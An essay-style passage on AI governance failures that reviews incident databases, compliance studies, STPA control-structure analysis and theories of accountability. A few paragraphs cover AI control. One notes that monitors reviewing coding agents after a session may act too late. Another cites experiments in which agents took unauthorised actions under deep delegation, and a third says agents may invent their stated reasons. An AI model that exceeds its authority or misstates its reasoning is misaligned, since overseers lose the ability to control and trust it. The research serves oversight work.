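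The other prominent taxonomy comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and classifies harm. It distinguishes tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Annotators also record whether the harm occurred, nearly occurred or may still occur. In 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covered the whole database.

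Neither taxonomy is much use for studying governance. Suppose the database had an entry for each version of the benefits office case. GMF annotators would describe a fraud detector that misread irregular pay, and CSET annotators would record a financial loss. Both entries would get the same labels, even though in one office nobody had the authority to suspend the model and in the other the caseworkers' forms never reached the person who did. The database also names the developer and deployer of each system, but listing "the city" as the deployer would not show who in the city could have stopped the model.

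Pittaras and McGregor knew that incidents usually have organisational causes too, and they planned to add the perspective of governance experts later. As of 2024, GMF still covered only technical causes.

### Whose failures make the news

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025 and warned against treating them as a representative sample. Journalists prefer stories that are surprising or controversial. Only a small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and almost all of those come from English-language media. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters have sent only one. One prolific submitter reported stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when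 time ran out.

The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how often something happens. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. That could reflect changes in the harm, in what editors find newsworthy, or both. Entries also differ greatly in scale. In the AI Incident Database, a single car crash counts as one incident, and so does the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud.

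These biases probably distort the picture of governance more than the picture of harm. A reporter can photograph a crashed car, but needs a source inside the office or a public inquiry to find out that a team leader had been closing complaint forms to meet a target.

### What people did afterwards

The response to an incident is often more visible than its causes. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, first posted in March 2026, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues classified responses across all three collections. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, read one news article for each of 9,705 entries and list everything that anyone reportedly did after the incident. It found no such actions in 2,803 articles. The model then gave up to five labels to each remaining entry, except for nine lost to a formatting problem.

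Popchanovska and colleagues based their categories on a taxonomy of risk mitigations that researchers at MIT had compiled from 13 published frameworks. Many of the responses in the news had no subcategory of their own in that taxonomy, so the team added nine to the existing 23. The additions include lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation, the withdrawal of a product or feature, and denial. Of the 23,994 labels the model assigned, 9,629 (40%) were in the added subcategories.

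A list compiled from other lists had no separate names for two fifths of what people reportedly did, which is probably the best evidence for starting from incidents. But the figure overstates how much was missing. About a third of the 9,629 labels are for investigations and for training and support, which the MIT taxonomy already covered in part. The taxonomy was also about measures that an organisation plans in advance to reduce risk, so being sued was outside its scope.

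Responses to incidents show something about authority and accountability. If a company withdraws a feature after complaints, somebody there had the power to withdraw it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done, so an outside body could demand an account from the company and impose consequences. The AI Incident Database's labels for cause and harm would not show either of these facts.

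The labels show much less about escalation. An office that suspended its model a day after the first complaint would get the same label as one that had ignored 200 complaints. The labels also cover both promises and actions, because journalists report the two in much the same words. Denial accounts for only about 1% of the labels, and Popchanovska and colleagues think this is an undercount because avoidance through silence or delay seldom produces an article. Some of the labels are odd. For example, the labelling model classified an executive's reply to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you", as denial.

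Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 of the entries independently. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the annotators and the model saw only the names of the subcategories, so the test doesn't show whether the labels follow the definitions.

Richards and colleagues give a much bleaker picture of responses in the AI Incident Database. Its editors began tagging responses in 2023, and only 48 of the 962 incidents had any. Of the 163 tagged reports, about five were official statements that a developer or deployer made voluntarily. Popchanovska and colleagues found responses in 95% of the entries they took from the same database. Both figures can be right, because Popchanovska and colleagues also counted lawsuits, police investigations, apologies and promises by anyone. The public record mostly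 contains reactions from people other than the developer or deployer. Even the few official statements gave no details of what the organisation had learned or would do differently, which someone building a catalogue of governance failures would most want to know.

Knowing who is responsible doesn't seem to make a response much more likely either. In 45% of all incidents, the system's developer and deployer were the same known organisation, but these made up only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents where neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. The responses to these incidents came from victims, parents and legislators.

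### Checking incidents against the rules

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, made the most direct attempt to find governance failures in the AI Incident Database. They checked news reports of incidents for any sign that the organisation had taken the steps expected after deployment under the EU's AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

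The initial dataset had 1,365 records. Limiting these to 2020–2026 and to incidents relevant to governance after deployment left 1,123. Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two rounds of manual review then removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving a final sample of 480 incidents.

Software searched the reports and the database's fields for evidence on nine provisions. It coded each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. The table uses Mumtaz and colleagues' names for the provisions.

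| Provision | What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72) | How the incident came to light, and words about monitoring | No evidence in 77.1% |
| Serious-incident reporting (AI Act, Article 73) | Severity, and evidence of a report | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Monitoring (NIST, MANAGE 1) | Evidence of monitoring | Absent in 90.6% |
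| Response (NIST, MANAGE 2) | Words about remedy or correction | Absent in 92.7% |
| Communication (NIST, MANAGE 3) | Words about disclosure or transparency | Absent in 90.6% |
| Decommissioning (NIST, MANAGE 4) | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown | Present in 57.5% |
| Accountability (NIST, GOVERN 4) | Words about responsibility or investigation | Absent in 91.5% |
| Safeguards for automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) and breach notification (Articles 33–34) | Words about human oversight, explanation or notification | Unclear overall in 92.2% of the 219 incidents under the GDPR |

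Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the other 456. The organisation complied at least partially with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues consider this difference their most important finding. They conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly contributes to it, and they recommend that organisations start with such monitoring.

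### Why the contrast is partly built in

The percentages correspond to about 21 of 24 incidents and 24 of 456. But the software counted how an incident came to light as part of its evidence for monitoring, so incidents caught by a company's own monitoring were bound to do well. More surprisingly, about three of the 24 didn't count as even partially compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues correctly report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, but chance was never the likely explanation.

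They also cite a similar gap under the NIST framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the rest. They treat this as support from a second, independent framework. But monitoring is one of the five NIST provisions they coded, so part of this gap also comes from the coding itself.

More generally, software can find only what a journalist chose to write. A journalist covering a faulty chatbot has no reason to mention that the company has a risk committee, and the analysis then records the omission as a missing accountability structure. The result depends heavily on how researchers read the articles. Mumtaz and colleagues found words about responsibility or investigation in only 8.5% of their incidents, while Popchanovska and colleagues found a reported investigation in 43% of the entries they classified from the same database.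 The samples differ, and Popchanovska and colleagues kept the scams and deepfakes that police are likely to investigate. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the lack of such words in the other 91.5% of Mumtaz and colleagues' incidents reflects the search method at least as much as the organisations.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Recall, suspension or shutdown appears in 57.5% of incidents, but a response appears in only 7.3%, although shutting a system down is surely a response. Mumtaz and colleagues then treat the 92.7% of incidents described without words about remedy or correction as having lacked "incident response plans" beforehand. An organisation could have followed an excellent plan and still fallen into that group. They also report that 99.6% of incidents lack evidence of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk data processing, but this assessment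 isn't among the nine provisions they say they coded. The remaining 0.4% matches two incidents out of 480, so the figure seems to include the 261 incidents to which the GDPR did not apply.

The word "non-compliant" also needs care, because in most of the 480 incidents, and possibly all of them, the organisation had no legal duty under Article 72 of the EU AI Act to do what it supposedly failed to do. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, but the comparison uses every incident. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, four years into the sample period, and the duties for most high-risk systems will not start until December 2027. NIST published its framework in 2023, and because it is voluntary, organisations cannot violate it.

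Several of the NIST labels are wrong too. In NIST's framework, accountability structures come under GOVERN 2, not GOVERN 4, and monitoring after deployment comes under MANAGE 4, not MANAGE 1. The NIST percentages therefore apply to the words in the middle column of the table, not the provisions in the left one.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge many limits. They describe the sample as publicly visible failures rather than a census, and say their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment. They note that 24 incidents is a small group, that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems that companies found and fixed themselves. They have not yet compared the software's coding with that of experts. These caveats are sensible, but they are in tension with the conclusion that governance failures are "pervasive" and "systemic".

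### What the counts still show

The 5% figure describes how publicly known failures become public, but it doesn't show that companies rarely catch their own mistakes. Automated monitors caught most of the incidents in the cloud-service records that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Those records came from inside the services, where a fault is recorded even if no customer hears of it. The contrast with 5% gives a rough idea of how much a collection of news stories leaves out.

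The finding on recalls and suspensions is the most informative about decision authority. Some of those articles may mention only a demand for a shutdown, but in many cases somebody evidently could stop the system and did. According to Mumtaz and colleagues, this typically happened only after harm and under outside pressure. A catalogue with only the entry "nobody could stop it" would miss these cases, so it would also need one entry for people who could stop the system but acted too late and another for people who never got the warning. News reports seldom contain enough detail to choose between those two.

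The GDPR was in force throughout the period and carries heavy fines, yet in 92.2% of the incidents it applied to, the public record didn't show whether the organisation had followed the rules. The organisations may have had good safeguards, but a journalist, claimant or researcher could not have found out from the coverage.

### When investigators publish their findings

Incident records can support much richer categories when someone with access has investigated the incident. Richards and colleagues describe Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational, cultural and technical ones. He could do this because the crash was a transport accident, so official investigators examined it and published their findings. Most entries in the AI Incident Database have no such report.

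The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to its monitor, and these should contain more about who knew what and who could act. The AI Act will eventually require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers would use the draft form to describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and would leave the root causes to a final report. But the duty applies only once serious harm has occurred. If the review officer at the benefits office got a warning through in time, the office would have nothing to report, and nobody elsewhere would learn about the near miss.

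## The case that breakdowns lie in how controls interact

Investigators with full access to an organisation can still miss the cause of a breakdown if they look only for the person, rule or device that failed, because sometimes every part worked as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car-hire company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the boat's movement set off the device. Nobody could drive the cars off at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

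Several safety scientists, including Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, think many serious accidents arise from how controls interact. In their view, safety depends on how the parts of a system control one another, so a list of broken parts will often miss the cause.

### Accidents that come from the design

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave an early and gloomy version of this view in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He blamed a combination of complexity and "tight coupling". AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book, explains that in a complex system no operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. In a tightly coupled system, people can't easily pause a process once it has begun. Small faults can then combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can step in. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from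 the system's design, not because it happens often. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* points out that complexity and coupling don't produce accidents alone, so something still has to set one off.

An encyclopedia article on *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where an oil rig drilled into a salt mine under the lake in 1980. The lake drained in seven hours. The rig and mine operators had not understood how their operations were connected, and afterwards they blamed one another instead of examining the system as a whole.

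The link between score and payment in the earlier benefits example is quite tight, because the office holds the payment first and investigates later. If the office went on paying during the investigation, a bad score would waste the caseworker's time, but the nurse would not lose her flat. This would protect her whether the head of benefits lacked authority, never got the warning or acted too late. The drawback is that the office would pay some fraudsters for longer.

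Perrow also warned that precautions make a system more complex and can therefore create new kinds of accident. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* mentions Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Adding a second reviewer at the benefits office might make both reviewers less careful, because each would count on the other. Adding a new control for every entry in a catalogue carries the same risk.

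Leveson's side is more hopeful. *Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that people usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident by removing hazards, simplifying the system or loosening its coupling.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how organisations that start out safe can drift towards the limits of safety. Managers look for savings and staff look for easier ways to work, and each adjustment slightly reduces the safety margin. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated this drift on a computer, and pressure to perform pushed the simulated organisation closer to disaster. The simulation shows that the theory is internally consistent, but not how often real organisations drift.

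In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how drift looked to the people involved. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, followed the procedures and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. The engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and did not think they were breaking them.

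Suppose the review officer at the benefits office has a busy month and takes eight working days to answer forms instead of five. Nobody complains, and a year later eight days is normal. Caseworkers who need a quicker answer stop sending forms. The head of benefits sees fewer forms, concludes that the model has improved, and skips the monthly sample in August. Each step is understandable, but together they leave the office without a working safeguard. An auditor checking against a catalogue would still find a named decision-maker and an escalation path.

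However, drift is much easier to see afterwards. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable. Plenty of offices let deadlines slip without hurting anyone, but sociologists rarely study those cases.

### Leveson's control structures

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller*, which can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, gives instructions to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about it. The controller decides what to do using a *process model*, its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, even a sensible controller can give a dangerous instruction or fail to give a necessary one.

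At the benefits office, the head of benefits is a controller, and the fraud model and the payments it holds are the controlled process. The instruction is to suspend the fraud model. The monthly sample and the caseworkers' forms are feedback. The process model is what the head believes about the fraud model's accuracy.

Most controllers are also controlled by someone else. The city council instructs the head of benefits, who instructs the team leaders. Leveson calls the whole hierarchy of controllers, instructions and feedback a *control structure*. Diagrams of a control structure use downward arrows for instructions and upward arrows for feedback. The arrows show only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the instructions or sends honest feedback. Popchanovska and colleagues use the same model to explain why corporate denial after an AI incident is a problem. The denial blocks or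 delays the feedback that regulators and courts need to act.

Familiar management terms also fit the control loop. In the April 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson associates responsibility with the controller and authority with the instructions it can give, and says that feedback provides at least part of accountability. For Bovens, feedback would not be enough, because someone must also be able to question the controller and impose consequences. The tribunal would therefore need its own place in the diagram, with its power to order a payment shown as one of the instructions.

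The method based on this model is called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA. It has four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. At the benefits office, the loss is an honest claimant without money for rent. The dangerous state is one in which the office holds honest claims past the date when people need the money.
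2. They draw the control structure.
3. They take each instruction and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe instruction might have no effect.

For the third step, Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the power to suspend the model.

| Kind of unsafe action | What could happen | A possible reason |
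|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary instruction | The model keeps running although most held claims are honest | The monthly sample makes the model look better than it is |
| The controller gives an instruction that does harm | The head suspends the model and all payments stop | The payment software cannot process a claim without a score |
| The instruction comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The head suspends the model after rents have fallen due | Reports of patterns reach the head only once a month |
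| The instruction ends too soon or lasts too long | The head restarts the model before the vendor has corrected it | The vendor tested its update only on people with regular pay |

### What "unclear decision authority" leaves out

In all four rows, everybody knows that the head of benefits may suspend the model, so the catalogue entry "unclear decision authority" fits none of them. Clearer authority could even make one of them worse. If the payment software needs a score for every claim, a head who is confident of that authority could cut off the whole city's benefits by suspending the model.

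The monthly sample shows how a failure can arise when all the staff do their jobs well. Suppose the office draws the sample from claims still on hold at the end of the month. It has held 200 claims, of which 120 are honest, so the head ought to suspend the model. But the caseworkers have already released 80 of the honest claims. Only 40 of the remaining 120 are honest, including the nurse's, so the model appears to the head to be right two times out of three. Each honest claim the caseworkers release before the end of the month makes the model look more accurate.

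A reviewer who checked the controls one at a time would probably pass them all. The caseworkers correct errors, somebody draws a sample every month, and the head follows the rule about suspension. The reviewer would find the flaw only by tracing how the caseworkers' corrections affect the head's understanding of the model. To fix it, the office only has to sample from all the claims it held during the month.

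Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal the problem. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need and people who get feedback but can't act on it. The benefits office had both after its reorganisation, when the IT director controlled the software but the forms went to the head of benefits, who couldn't change it. Leveson and Thomas also describe a trade-off that the advice to "name an owner" leaves out. If several people can each stop a process, one of them may act quickly, but each may also leave it to the others. A single chain of command makes it clearer whose job it is but slows the response.

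### Applications to AI

Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality help decide who is eligible for benefits using Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues used STPA to analyse how the municipality governs Avola. They interviewed municipal staff and ran workshops in which staff, ombudsman researchers and civil society groups added to a map of the control structure.

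The municipality passes each complaint to the caseworker who handled the claim. Its impact assessment gave no error rate, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues concluded that staff might settle complaints one by one without ever reviewing them together. In that case nobody would ask the developer for a change, and a systematic error would stay in the program. The municipality has a complaints procedure and a human who makes the final decision, so it could meet both requirements on a checklist and still have this problem.

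The analysis describes only what could happen. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they did not talk to its developers. Only eight people took part. The ombudsman researchers were rather unimpressed by the map, and one of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's systems. They reconstructed the company's controls from public documents, and chose not to use failure mode and effects analysis because it examines components one by one. The documents described four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out: maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk,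 pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. Real companies may have assigned people to all of these tasks without saying so publicly.

A reviewer using a decent catalogue would have found most of these gaps, since "nobody is named who can pause the system" is a case of missing decision authority. The findings on timing are harder to get from a list. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after its session has ended, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the code. By then, even someone with full authority to stop the agent would be too late to prevent the merge.

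Carlucci and colleagues also describe a version of Rasmussen's drift in which staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the agent writes more and more code. The same pressures cause all these changes, so controls meant to back one another up weaken together. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a company's records. They also acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards.

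*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests connecting the method to AI companies' existing practices. If an action becomes unsafe only once a model has a certain ability, a company has a reason to set a capability threshold there. The company can also use the analysis's scenarios to check for gaps in its *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough.

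### Several agents and no single decision

Analysts have to identify the controllers to draw a control structure, but Solozobov (April 2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that systems of several AI agents may have no single point where decisions are made.

Suppose the city replaces its fraud model with a group of agents. To check the nurse's claim, a coordinating agent has one agent fetch her pay records and another compare them with her declared income. The second agent queries an outside company's model about what irregular pay usually means. The coordinator combines the results and holds the payment. The nurse asks who decided that she looked like a fraudster, but no single step contains that decision. Solozobov calls this *decision diffusion*.

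The evidence is also scattered across the agents' separate logs, which record what each agent did but often not why it was allowed to. Responsibility is hard to assign too, because the coordinator is nominally in charge but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, and those agents work without knowing the wider context. This is the problem of many hands again, without the chain of command that usually limits it in human organisations.

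Solozobov compared four designs by how many of six kinds of evidence, such as the logic behind a decision, the thresholds and any override, each produces automatically. Fixed rules produce five of the six, a mixture of rules and machine learning three, machine learning with human review one, and a system of several agents none. The last score is zero partly because the marking was strict, since extra logging could recover some of the evidence for two of the six kinds. Solozobov made all the ratings alone and did not test them on running systems.

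The wider worry has some experimental support. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents took more unauthorised actions as tasks passed through more levels of delegation, at least in some hierarchies. Agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, so a second agent may be a much weaker check on the first than it appears.

Even a complete record may not reveal an error. Solozobov points out that when a system wrongly clears a case, usually nothing later exposes the mistake, while a wrongly flagged case typically leads to a review or an appeal. But if a welfare claimant has no usable way to appeal, the record of a wrongful hold on a payment looks the same as the record of a justified hold. The nurse, whose case the tribunal could not hear, was in this position before the city had any agents.

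Solozobov proposes that each agent should record the task it received, the limits it checked and the work it passed on, and that a shared label should connect these records. This works only if every agent cooperates, and an outside company may not reveal how its model reached an answer. An agent may also invent its stated reasons afterwards, so Solozobov would want independent records of which checks ran.

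An advocate of control structures can partly answer this by starting with large units, as Leveson and Thomas advise. They draw a whole flight crew as one controller before separating the pilots. The city could likewise treat all its agents as one unit and have a person approve every hold. This would create a clear control point even without a clear decision point. But this person would have little basis for approving or rejecting a hold, which in Leveson's terms is missing feedback.

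### The catalogue-makers' reply

People who favour catalogues can reply that Leveson has one too, since the four kinds of unsafe control action are a list written in advance. Leveson and Thomas call it "provably complete", but completeness is easy to achieve here. A controller either gives an instruction or doesn't, and the other two categories only add detail about timing and duration. Thinking of the circumstances and reasons is harder, and analysts use lists for that as well. Carlucci and colleagues sorted their scenarios into types such as "procedural delay" and "feedback missing or delayed", which would fit into a catalogue of governance failure modes. The number of kinds also varies in practice, since de Troya and colleagues cite the handbook for a list of nine.

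Catalogues can also include interactions. Iyer has a cluster for failures at the boundary between teams. Pan and colleagues, who adapt failure mode and effects analysis, describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed. The benefits office's misleading sample could also become an entry, perhaps "corrected errors are missing from the data used to judge the system". Other offices could then check for it without doing the analysis themselves, though somebody would have to trace the interaction before the entry could be written.

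The stronger objection is that this kind of analysis takes too many resources. Leveson and Thomas say STPA has turned out much cheaper than older methods, but they are comparing it with long engineering studies, whereas an official can go through a short catalogue in an afternoon. De Troya and colleagues needed interviews, several workshops and a team of researchers to analyse one program. The municipality's register lists 18 systems in use, and it apparently lacked the expertise or resources to complete even the impact assessment for Avola properly. Few offices like it will analyse all their systems this way.

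They could start with a smaller analysis, though. According to Leveson and Thomas, it can begin with one controller, one instruction and one controlled process. The benefits office could examine just the power to suspend its model, and might find the problem with the sample in a morning.

### Evidence that would favour either side

Leveson's best evidence is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team used HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation, and produced 436 actions. It missed a problem with a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time, used STPA and identified the causes of the incident without knowing it had happened. This is impressive, but it is one plant, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA and says herself that very few scientific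 comparisons exist.

Researchers could run a similar test on AI governance. They would need failures that investigators have examined thoroughly but that participants would not recognise. One team would use a catalogue and another would use STPA. Both would have the same number of hours and see only documents that existed before the failure. The researchers should also include some organisations where nothing went wrong, to see how often each team raises a false alarm. If the team with the catalogue found most of the causes, few offices would have reason to pay for more than a catalogue.

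Repairs would also provide evidence. If offices name a clear decision-maker and that kind of failure stops, the catalogue entry identified something important. If the failures recur for another reason, such as late feedback or a misleading sample, that would support Leveson's view.

Testing whether drift explains failures requires measurements taken before they happen. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per human reviewer. If these figures got worse mainly in organisations that later had a serious failure, Rasmussen would have a strong case. If they got worse nearly everywhere, drift would explain much less than it seems to in hindsight.

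## The case that incentives and power matter more than the categories

Suppose a city councillor proposes adding one sentence to the benefits office's rules, naming the person who may suspend the fraud model. The sentence would take ten minutes to write, but the head of benefits objects that the software belongs to IT, the IT director objects that benefits are not a technical matter, and the vendor would rather keep suspension out of the contract. A year later the rules still name nobody. A reviewer who recorded "unclear decision authority" would be right, but readers would think somebody had forgotten to name a person, when leaving the rules unchanged suited the head of benefits, the IT director and the vendor.

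Some philosophers, lawyers and social scientists think many failures of AI governance serve someone's interests. Unclear responsibility protects whoever would otherwise be held accountable, and "weak escalation" can mean that managers prefer not to hear bad news. Leveson's diagrams have a similar limitation, because they can show that a controller lacks feedback but not that the controller prefers not to have it.

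### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials have contributed to a decision, people usually blame either whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. Blaming the person at the top can mean condemning a minister for something no minister could have known, and blaming everyone treats a clerk who objected like the manager who ignored the objection.

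Thompson would rather look at each official separately and ask whether the person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether the person acted voluntarily. Officials have standard excuses on both points, for instance that they did not know or had no choice, and a critic can examine these one at a time.

At the benefits office, the team leader who closed the forms clearly contributed to the nurse's loss. She could read the forms, and her targets put pressure on her to close them but didn't force her to. The IT director may never have heard about the forms, which is a better excuse, but a much weaker one if he had asked not to receive them. Responsibility is harder to establish when many people are involved, but someone who concludes that nobody was responsible may have accepted excuses that a few questions would have shown to be inadequate.

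### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published an early catalogue of governance failures in computing, *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She listed four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In 2022 she joined Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* to revise the list for machine learning. They attribute the barriers partly to honest confusion about who is to blame and partly to people avoiding blame on purpose.

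The problem of many hands already existed when one company's software relied on modules and hardware from others. With machine learning, different groups may define the task, choose the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use. They often start with a model that a large company has already trained, itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still call tracing harm through these stages "an addressable technical challenge", so they don't accept that it is impossible.

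The second barrier is the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards. Better debugging tools can make once-unavoidable errors preventable, so that letting them through becomes negligent. But machine learning also makes some errors unavoidable, because every statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate. If it misses a tumour, the developer can call the miss inevitable, whether it was one of the expected errors or the result of badly chosen training data.

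Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part but has no intentions. A newer version of this excuse relies on mathematics. If a cancer detector is wrong in 6% of cases, its developers can treat that error rate as a property of the system, although somebody decided it was good enough. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded to evidence of racial bias by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and that its program met one of them. The definitions do conflict, but people still had to choose which one to meet. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer can switch between excuses, calling a single mistake a bug and then, if that fails, saying that the model as a whole performs as specified.

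Ownership without liability is the barrier that best supports the case about power. Software companies claimed strong property rights over their products but used licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products caused. Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern among AI vendors, some of which cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits. Manufacturers also blame users, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The industry has a lot of influence over the laws that would make it liable.

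The first three barriers make it hard to work out who is at fault, while the fourth can leave a victim without compensation even when everyone knows. The fourth is also stronger evidence than vagueness alone that unclear responsibility is convenient for companies. If a company can specify exactly who owns a model but not who is responsible for its mistakes, it probably hasn't tried very hard to work that out.

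The barriers can be weakened, though. Many computer scientists developed ways to correct discriminatory models instead of dismissing them as an unavoidable product of biased data. Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability for some harms, under which whoever is best placed to prevent the harm must compensate victims even without proof of fault. If the fraud model's vendor had to pay every honest claimant whose money the office held, it would have a good reason to test the model on shift workers. It might also charge the city more or stop selling to benefits offices.

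### Blame for the nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the people who operate automated systems can similarly end up absorbing blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes, but in a situation other people had designed. Writers have since applied Elish's term to the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash.

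Sometimes an operator has control in little more than name. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had confusing displays, too little training and ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. A milder version could happen in the benefits office. If a caseworker has 90 seconds for each held payment and leaves the nurse's on hold, an inquiry will find the caseworker's name on the decision and may well record "human error", while the manager who set the time limit will be harder to identify.

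Adding a human reviewer may not repair a governance failure. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. In his view, requiring oversight therefore makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and reduces the pressure on vendors and policymakers to defend it.

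Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. His criticism applies most strongly to people who check decisions one at a time. The head of benefits, who can suspend the whole model based on a properly drawn sample, has a different and probably easier job. But an office that appoints a reviewer just to fix the "no human reviewer" gap may only have given itself someone to blame.

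### Responsibility along the supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who coined "accountability horizon", also point to differences in power along the supply chain. A few large companies supply AI services to many customers and set the standard terms. A customer may have to accept responsibility for how it uses a model that it has no right to inspect.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a language model before any user types a question. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a supply chain can add its own instructions but see only those it added, even though the other instructions can change the model's answers considerably. If the benefits office used a chatbot to answer claimants, its staff could follow all their own procedures and still not know what instructions other organisations had given it.

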